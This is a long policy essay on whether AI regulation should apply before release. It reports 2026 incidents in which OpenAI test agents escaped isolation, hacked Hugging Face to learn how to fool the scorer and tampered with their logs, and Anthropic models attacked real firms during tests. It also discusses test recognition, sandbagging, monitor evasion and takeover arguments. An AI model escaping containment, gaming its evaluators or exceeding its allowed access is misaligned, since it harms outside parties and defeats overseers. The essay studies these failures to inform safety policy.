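Many critics deny that AI is exceptional. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* considers it ahistorical to treat AI as an outlier instead of the latest in a line that includes aviation, nuclear power, drugs and cybersecurity. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new scholarship, a review of Sharkey's work argues that earlier technologies were also hard to understand when they were new, but the law still managed to govern them. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that tort and consumer law already covers how AI companies develop their technology as well as how they deploy it. She also asks Congress for mandatory testing and independent supervision, citing the regulation of banks, drugs and nuclear assets.

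These critics are right that AI has precedents, but several of those precedents are not ordinary products. A nuclear operator needs permission to build and run a plant, and supervisors monitor a bank for as long as it operates. Critics who compare AI to nuclear power and banking therefore accept much of the conclusion that it differs from ordinary products, even though they deny that it is new.

In *Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute asks the US Senate to class the development of certain advanced AI systems as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that American courts already apply to activities such as blasting. Developers would then be liable for harm caused by that work even if they had not been careless and had never sold anything. The category is related to a rule from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded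 a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion could hold even if tests worked well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do: a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, but no comparable theory connects a model's test scores to its behaviour in use. Even with such a theory, developers should test an unreleased model before their staff use it widely if it can do serious harm, as METR recommends. Requiring those tests would be a rule on building and running AI.

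The case for making developers ask permission in advance would be weaker if all harm could be repaired or paid for. Courts could order developers to pay for damage done by unreleased models, under negligence law or the stricter rule for dangerous activities. Nvidia's Jensen Huang takes roughly this view, saying in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry are sufficient. But laws against breaking into computers also apply before a model is released, so his position already goes beyond product regulation.

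The argument would be weakest if no serious harm could occur before release. A government could then let developers build any model and forbid the release of those they could not show to be safe, as countries do with foreign animals. It might still inspect the development process for evidence about the finished model, but only if the developer wanted to release it. To show that serious harm can occur earlier, supporters of the conclusion can point to theft, without having to prove that an AI system could escape by itself. If a criminal steals an unreleased model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, a rule that takes effect at release comes too late, even if the model does exactly what the criminal asks.

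The claim that product regulation will fail where it matters most is too sweeping. In Lawfare, Sharkey proposes regulating AI like drugs, with strict review before marketing and lawsuits afterwards. Drug regulators step in before a company exposes anyone to a new compound. If an unreleased model can endanger outsiders, they are exposed once the developer trains it or starts using it, so a regulator following the same principle would begin at that stage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that many fields already combine rules at several stages of a product's life. The conclusion requires only that rules that take effect at sale are not enough by themselves.

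It does not require a difference in kind either. Such a difference matters more for how many mistakes a government can tolerate. Investigators can learn from an airliner crash because people can still fix the cause afterwards. If a single failure could take away that ability, the case for demanding proof of safety in advance would be much stronger. Huang, who opposes new rules, would go further if developers had no way to contain their experiments. In that case, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. But he does not think they are in that position. Dina (2026) reports in *Don't ship the product* that he regards containment as an engineering problem, which testers can solve by isolating their agents properly.

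## Whether the harm can come before release

Before 2026, the claim that a model could seriously harm outsiders before its release rested mostly on hypothetical scenarios and the risk that the model would be stolen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, looking for a way to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6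 Sol also took part, without the commercial version's safeguards.

Outside companies suffered much of the damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had used other people's accounts on four services. OpenAI's own products kept working and its customers' data was not affected, so an inspection of only those products would have found nothing wrong.

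The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken over a piece of internal software, which OpenAI takes offline |
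| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its own agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. By then Hugging Face had already cut the agents off.

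Other incidents happened even before the tests, while OpenAI was still training its models. On 8 May, an agent that was supposed to complete a spreadsheet could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to break into internal software to get online, but failed. Five days later, another agent searched Hugging Face for a file using a user's credentials, which somebody had left exposed on the internet. Neither agent was taking a hacking test. These incidents did little or no harm, but a rule that took effect at the first pre-release evaluation would have missed them too.

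The incident injured nobody, and OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the research model and related models over the next nine days. By the test for a difference in kind, this was an ordinary accident, because people could still correct the problem. But their ability to do so was less secure than this suggests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that monitored its security. And if the agents had broken into a hospital instead of a website for programmers, the harm could have been much worse and come just as early.

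### Misaligned, but not plotting against people

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they joined in because it might help the other agents cheat.

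Within hours of making contact with each other, they had worked out how to produce the test answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check whether the answers had been found legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found, and the effort did not improve their scores.

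The agents were therefore misaligned, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to mislead the scorer. The agents damaged a company that had no part in the test because they were too determined to pass it. This harm did not require them to set out to escape their overseers, as AI systems do in some accounts of loss of control.

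These conclusions have limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they relied on other AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of the material because there was so much of it. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most product rules would not have covered even that share, because the version in the test was not the one on sale.

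### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. All four occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

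The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, one of which belonged to a security company. It then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
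- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran parts of the tests with stronger clues that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by luck in the original incident, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

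Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the harm they might cause. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It considers the behaviour a more severe form of known failings rather than a new kind of misalignment. It has also arranged for METR to investigate independently.

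Outsiders suffered the harm during a test, whether the cause was a badly configured machine or a reckless model, so the cause makes little difference to the question of timing. It does matter for the remedy, because properly isolating the machine would fix the bad configuration but not a reckless model.

Such incidents seem to be rare. The four incidents involved seven test runs in total, and Anthropic found no others as severe when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, and its first search had missed the January case. Rare incidents are also easy to overlook. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, and the January break-in was not discovered for about seven months.

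In one respect, these models were more dangerous before release than they would have been afterwards. Developers turn off safeguards for hacking tests to measure a model's full capabilities. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. OpenAI likewise believes that its commercial safeguards would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. Product regulation assumes that products are more dangerous after release, but a model under test can endanger anyone whose computer it can reach.

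A product regulator would ask for tests like these, so simply requiring more of them could create more opportunities for this type of accident. Having a public body run the tests would not remove the risk either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

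### "Don't ship the product"

On 23 September 2026, The New York Times released an interview in which its podcast host Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about the Hugging Face incident. Huang's company, Nvidia, now owns Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang described an agent as software that plans how to reach an objective. He blamed the incident on poor isolation and on OpenAI's failure to tell its agents which ways of reaching the objective were off limits.

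Klein asked what should happen if the laboratories did not know how to align their agents. Huang replied that they should not ship the product. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not released the system in question, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Huang then said that a laboratory that understands what went wrong in an experiment should fix the cause and improve its procedures, but that laboratories must close if they say they have no way to contain their experiments. When Klein asked about a company that had lost control of its own technology, Huang promised that Nvidia would shut down in that position.

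This reply has considerable merit. It requires no theory about what AI systems want, and it leaves responsibility with the people who run the experiments. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the contractor's machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI's staff had several warnings they could have acted on. Better procedures might well have prevented all the break-ins described here.

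But the advice not to ship would have prevented none of them. OpenAI followed that advice, since it never shipped the research model or planned to. A few days earlier, Huang had said that AI companies should go "as fast as we can" but never ship products before they are ready, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. On this view, caution matters when deciding whether to release a product, so a developer that releases nothing doesn't need it. Huang's comparison with a carmaker that knows its next car is unsafe has the same weakness, because a car kept in the factory doesn't endanger the public.

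Huang's remark about shutting laboratories goes much further. It implies that a developer must contain its experiments even if it has no product or customers, and that a developer that can't should lose its whole business, which is a harsher penalty than any recall. Anyone who accepts this accepts a duty that begins before sale. The remaining disagreement is about who should enforce it and when they should step in.

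Huang's answer covers a laboratory that knows how to fix its problem and one that admits it cannot contain its experiments. It leaves out the most important case, a laboratory that wrongly believes it has contained them. OpenAI's staff made this mistake in early July. They found the software that their agents were abusing, made repairs and restarted the tests, and the agents got out again the next day. A laboratory in this position will not close voluntarily, because it sees no reason to. Huang's promise about Nvidia has the same problem, since a company that has lost control may be slow to find out.

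Huang supports outside safety auditors, comparing them to independent financial auditors. Financial auditors examine a company's accounts rather than the goods it sells, so safety auditors who worked the same way would look inside the laboratory. He also wants developers to devote far more of their effort to testing, and according to Dina, he thinks the computing power used for evaluations could grow tenfold. More testing may be wise, but developers would also have to contain each additional hacking test.

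### Plants, laboratories and drug trials

Critics who deny that AI is exceptional can accept that harm may come before release, since governments have long regulated dangerous activities before anything is sold. This is a good reply, and the details of those rules are useful.

In 1976, an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin over the surrounding towns. European governments responded with rules for sites that hold dangerous substances. In the current version, a site's duties depend on how much it holds. An operator with ten tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents, and one with 25 tonnes must also write a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The rules apply whether or not the chlorine is for sale. The authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.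 This is like Huang's rule about shutting laboratories, except that officials make the decision and can do so before an accident.

Drug trials are a less exact precedent, because a company always knows when it is about to give somebody an unapproved drug. OpenAI and Anthropic thought their models had no contact with outsiders, so a rule requiring permission before such contact would not have helped. To cover accidents like these, a rule has to apply to having or running a dangerous model, much as the Seveso rules apply to having the chlorine.

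The record of pathogen laboratories is less encouraging. American law requires laboratories to register before they may hold live anthrax. In 2015, a private laboratory discovered that a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, was alive, although the Army believed it had killed the bacteria. Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. As with Hugging Face, an outsider noticed that the people responsible had not made the material safe, as they thought they had. Rules that start before sale therefore do not guarantee containment, and it would be unfair to expect more of them for AI than for anthrax.

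These precedents weaken the claim that AI needs an entirely new category of regulation, but they support the claim that regulation should apply before release. The existing rules do not cover AI automatically. The Seveso rules depend on a list of hazardous substances, the anthrax rules on a list of pathogens, and the trial rules on the presence of a human subject. A model that can break into computers meets none of these conditions. Legislators would have to choose a different condition, and a few have begun to do so with laws that cover some internal deployment.

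### The gap in a release trigger

Serious harm can come before release, at least if breaking into several companies counts as serious. A rule triggered only by release therefore doesn't cover a model between the start of training and its release date. It never applies to a model that is never released, like OpenAI's research model, even if the developer uses it for years.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap without giving up the product-safety framing. They might treat a developer's first internal use of a model as a release and apply the usual duties from then on. That would have covered the hacking tests at OpenAI, and probably those at Anthropic. It would not have covered the agents that were already misbehaving in training in May, so lawmakers would have to start the duties earlier if they thought such episodes dangerous enough. They could also borrow from the rules for chemical sites, or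 leave developers to face ordinary negligence claims when their experiments hurt somebody.

The incidents do not settle whether advanced AI needs a new regulatory category. Many of the failings would be familiar to a factory inspector: a contractor misunderstood the instructions, staff let a process continue after an alarm, and managers did not know what another team had seen. But unlike chlorine in a tank, OpenAI's agents looked for a way out. They found a flaw in the software around them that its makers had not known about, and they found another after OpenAI's repairs.

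## Whether a test before release can show that a system is safe

Better isolation might have prevented the break-ins of 2026, but even a perfectly contained test provides only limited evidence about whether a model is safe.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that a model fails in some dangerous way with probability *p* each time somebody gives it a task. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives

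*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under what medical statisticians call the rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such trials.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. If customers give a model 100 million tasks a day, that rate means 100 failures a day, which is tolerable if a failure is a rude reply but not if it is an agent copying itself to a server that nobody can find. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can run far more trials than a drug company can. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. Even if every run had been independent and free of failures, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 47,000.

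Test runs are seldom independent. If 20 versions of a scenario differ only in the names, a model that passes one will probably pass the rest, so the set is closer to one trial than to 20. The trials also have to resemble real use. Success in programming tasks may be weak evidence that an agent can safely manage a company's payments. Finally, the evaluator has to be able to tell a pass from a failure. Korzekwa gives the example of people training a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object.

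The calculation changes if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and never fails those, but fails the others at the same rate *p* as in real use. The evaluator then sees a failure rate of only (1 − *r*)*p*, and *n* clean trials show only that *p* is below 3 ÷ ((1 − *r*)*n*). If the model recognises 19% of the tests, the evaluator needs 3.7 million clean trials instead of three million. If it recognises 90%, the evaluator needs 30 million, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Occasional recognition is therefore a minor problem, unless the model happens to recognise exactly the tests it would otherwise fail.

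Product regulators have dealt with this problem before. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn up their pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on real journeys. Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive software, and investigators could find it in the code. But an AI model can behave this way without anyone writing such an instruction, and researchers can't yet read a model's weights well enough to rule it out.

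### How often models recognise a test

In 2025, evaluators tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would go along with whatever political opinions they expressed. The model replied, "I think you're testing me", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The evaluators admitted that the test was somewhat clumsy, but models can also recognise better tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall,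 and Anthropic has since surpassed that model several times.

This measures how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. The limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic any one company sees.

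How often models recognize a test without being prompted varies widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on dangerous tasks for simulated robots, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes when it gave a single answer and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

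Researchers get these figures by reading a model's written reasoning, so the figures leave out any recognition that the model does not put into words. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore calls its very low count a lower bound. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and abilities, describes the rates of recognition as significant and "not always verbalized".

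Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which written recognition of a test had little effect on open-weight models' behavior. In another, it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and in a third, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. *SayDo* found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obvious tests may also have the most obvious dangers. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

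*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted the numbers it computes internally until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. But they knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it, and outside evaluators often have no access to a model's internals.

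### The dilemma for testers

The evidence so far is about models that sometimes detect that they are being tested. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about a future agent that deliberately passes tests. They call it a long-term planning agent, meaning a system designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. Michael Cohen explained the argument in a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus for the Center for AI Policy Podcast.

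An agent that maximises reward has a reason to take over the source of its reward and remove anyone who might interfere. To find out whether a particular agent would try, evaluators have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and the test causes the disaster it was meant to prevent. If the opportunity is fake and the agent knows it, the agent will behave well, because it can expect developers to deploy it only if it passes. Evaluators can still try a fake opportunity that the agent believes is real. Cohen accepts that this will work for a while, but expects it to stop working once an agent can tell that the opportunity is fake. By then, researchers might have published hundreds of papers on how well the method worked, but those papers would cover only weaker agents.

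Cohen and colleagues propose a ban on building such agents. In the interview, Cohen suggested enforcing it by estimating how much computation it would take to train a dangerous agent and forbidding anyone to use more than that. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, since they should not act much more competently than the people they imitate. He would also relax the rules once researchers could verify that such agents were safe.

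Cohen thinks some powerful agents could be safe. He has proposed one that works with a human operator inside a sealed room and whose only goal is the reward it receives during the current session. The session ends when the operator presses the button to open the door, so affecting the outside world cannot increase the agent's reward. The argument for its safety is based on its design rather than its behavior in a test. Cohen admits that the sealed room would make the agent inconvenient for many commercial purposes.

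One objection to the ban is that it would also cover harmless agents. Cohen concedes this and doubts that anybody can soon draw a boundary that excludes them. The exemption for imitators would probably cover few frontier models today. In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as weak reward-seekers whose abilities came mainly from imitating human text, but developers have since made much more use of rewards for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

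Critics can also deny that an agent trained with rewards will end up wanting reward. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual location, for example, was pursuing something other than reward. An agent with modest aims, or one that cares only about finishing its current task, might have little reason to take over anything. Cohen complains that many academics dismiss his argument as speculation without finding fault with its steps, but they could reasonably question this one. He would reply that the argument applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, and does not predict which agents developers will build.

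The dilemma also applies only to agents that could succeed in escaping human control. Evaluators can test individually whether a model can break out of an isolated machine, obtain money or copy its own weights, without giving it a real chance to do all three. If it clearly lacks these skills, they do not need to know whether it would use them. This works as long as the model is not deliberately doing badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability tests can therefore help justify releasing today's weaker models, even if no behavioural test could do so for the agents Cohen has in mind.

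*Position* (2025) also raises the danger of testing advanced agents in real environments. It proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Such a rule would at least depend on something evaluators can observe, although observing a sequence safely may still require a realistic test.

The 2026 incidents support one half of the dilemma, that testing a capable agent can be dangerous, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability. They don't support the other half. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had reason to believe they were in a simulation, but they behaved recklessly. The strategic agents that Cohen describes would have behaved well in order to pass. Li and colleagues mention that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognising a test can therefore make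 a model look worse as well as better.

### Grading the evidence from tests

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a paper on how well existing tests support fears about loss of control. They chose 19 influential studies and looked for evidence of eight properties that an AI system might need to escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments.

Three authors independently graded each assessment on construct validity (whether a test measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole property), and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They graded each kind of validity as reasonable, in need of caution, or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed evidence as speculative if any grade was insufficient. If the grades were mostly "in need of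 caution", they classed the evidence as "weakly plausible" when it supported the property and "weakly implausible" when it counted against it. If the grades were mostly reasonable, they used "highly" instead of "weakly".

The authors also worked out what stricter and more generous graders might have concluded.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter grading | More generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
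| Agency (acting independently towards goals) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
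| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. A property could get this grade if a model certainly had it but researchers had tested for it badly, or if the model almost certainly lacked it. The eight verdicts are not combined into an estimate of the danger, because nobody knows whether a system with all eight properties would escape control.

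Autonomous replication is speculative because the two studies of it disagree. One found that models could carry out important parts of the process, while the other found that they fell short. Neither showed a model completing the whole process despite realistic obstacles.

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, is the only property with a negative verdict. In the strongest of the 19 studies, models failed the tasks. In studies with positive results, it was hard to tell whether a model understood its situation or had memorised public test questions. The negative verdict is weak evidence about whether a 2026 model can recognise a test, though it seems to conflict with later evidence that models do. Uuk and colleagues assessed only models released up to mid-2025, and their definition of situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of its own properties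 and its ability to act on what it knows.

No study got the top grade for external validity. In the self-preservation experiments, for example, researchers put models in artificial crises where the threat to the model was explicit. The authors suspect that no responsible researcher could ever get a high grade when testing for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would have to give the model a real chance to do harm. This is close to Cohen's dilemma, but it does not fully explain the low verdicts. Under the grading rules, a study could have earned "highly plausible" with reasonable grades for the other two kinds of validity, but no study that supported a property did so.

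The assessment also has weaknesses. It favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results, and left out studies that did not discuss loss of control. Under its rules, an alarming result in an artificial experiment and a badly designed study that found nothing both count as "speculative". The 2026 break-ins happened too late to be included. They were accidents, not controlled experiments, but they happened on real companies' systems and so were more realistic than any of the studies.

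### A score for 13 models

Huang and colleagues went further in November 2026 and tried to predict failures. They ran 29 kinds of task on 13 frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce the score that multiplies ratings for motive, capability and evasion. They then wrote 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios, for a total of 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent that is short of memory can shut down another agent's program and pass this off as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a second model missed it when checking the record afterwards.

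Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, the rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57.

This is useful evidence that short, cheap tests can tell a developer something about how a model will behave over a longer task. The models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage, so they understood their circumstances well but showed little inclination to act against their overseers. The overall scores, from 0.06 to 0.17, are less reassuring than they look, since they are low partly because they come from multiplying three fractions. A model rated 0.5 on all three factors would score 0.125.

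The scenarios are less independent of the score than the correlation suggests, because the researchers built each one by combining a motive, a capability and a form of evasion that the score also measures. Some scenarios also push the model towards the harmful act. In one, the instructions order the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so a failure may show obedience more than any motive of the agent's own. The 20 versions of each scenario differ only in surface details, so passing all 400 cases would be much weaker evidence of safety than passing 400 independent trials.

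Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in contained simulations, not against real loss of control. They call for more realistic simulations, which would help. But a score that predicts behaviour in one simulation from behaviour in another cannot show whether a model acts differently when it classifies the stakes as real.

### Drugs and aircraft are not fully tested either

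Defenders of product regulation can reply that no regulator waits for complete proof of safety. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 1,000. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

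Aviation regulators want the failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of flying. Manufacturers instead test components, calculate how their failures could combine, and back this up with flight tests. Once an aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and regulators can ground the fleet.

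The comparison holds for many failures of AI models. If an agent sometimes deletes a customer's files, the first few cases do limited damage and show the developer what to fix. Developers can also revise their judgements, as drug regulators do. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in hacking tests.

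OpenAI has adopted a similar combination of tests and monitoring. It now monitors every case in which an outside customer lets GPT-6 Astra, a model introduced in September 2026, use software tools. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's ability to recognise tests limits what its alignment evaluations can show. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also monitors its internal use of such models and has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. These internal checks bring its approach closer to drug regulation, which begins before the first trial on people.

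The comparison with other products is weaker where a model might behave differently during a test. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, so a larger trial gives a better estimate of its side effects. Adding more tests doesn't help if the model can distinguish all of them from real use. Aircraft engineers can fill gaps in their tests with calculations about components, but nobody has an equivalent method for a model's weights.

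Monitoring may not catch what testing before release misses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Huang and colleagues told their monitor which forms of evasion to expect from one model, its average failure rate fell only from 32% to 30%. Retraining the model as well brought the rate down to 22%. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures and the monitor was fairly weak, so these figures do not predict failure rates in real use. They do show how much a monitor can miss even when it is told what to expect.

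Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, because people may be unable to detect the worst incidents, trace them to a particular system or recover from them. Five years passed before Merck withdrew Vioxx, and the delay harmed many patients, but it did not make the drug harder to withdraw. An AI agent that spent five years gaining access to other systems could be much harder to stop than it was at the start.

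## Whether the harm can be repaired or paid for

When tests and monitoring fail, the people whom an AI agent harms can still sue its developer. Jensen Huang relies heavily on this remedy. He told the Dreamforce software conference in September 2026 that no new laws were necessary, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked governments in his interview with Ezra Klein to apply existing laws, and said that laboratories whose experiments got out could face civil and even criminal liability.

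According to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* in The Indian Express, Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump White House, also hold that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. DT Next's October editorial urged victims to start suing, because judges need real cases before they can adapt old law to a new technology. Huang considers existing law sufficient, but the editorial called liability "an incomplete answer" and also wanted a federal commission to license new models. It recommended lawsuits in the meantime because it didn't expect Congress or the president to act soon.

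Whether he is right depends on the third premise of the argument for a difference in kind, which is that nobody can repair or pay for the worst harm. Courts handle small harms reasonably well.

### An agent in a stranger's network

Suppose an agent breaks into a freight company's network and deletes its booking records, and the company loses $5 million before it can rebuild them. The company has never dealt with the agent's developer. Under American law, it could sue the developer for negligence, defective design, or carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity.

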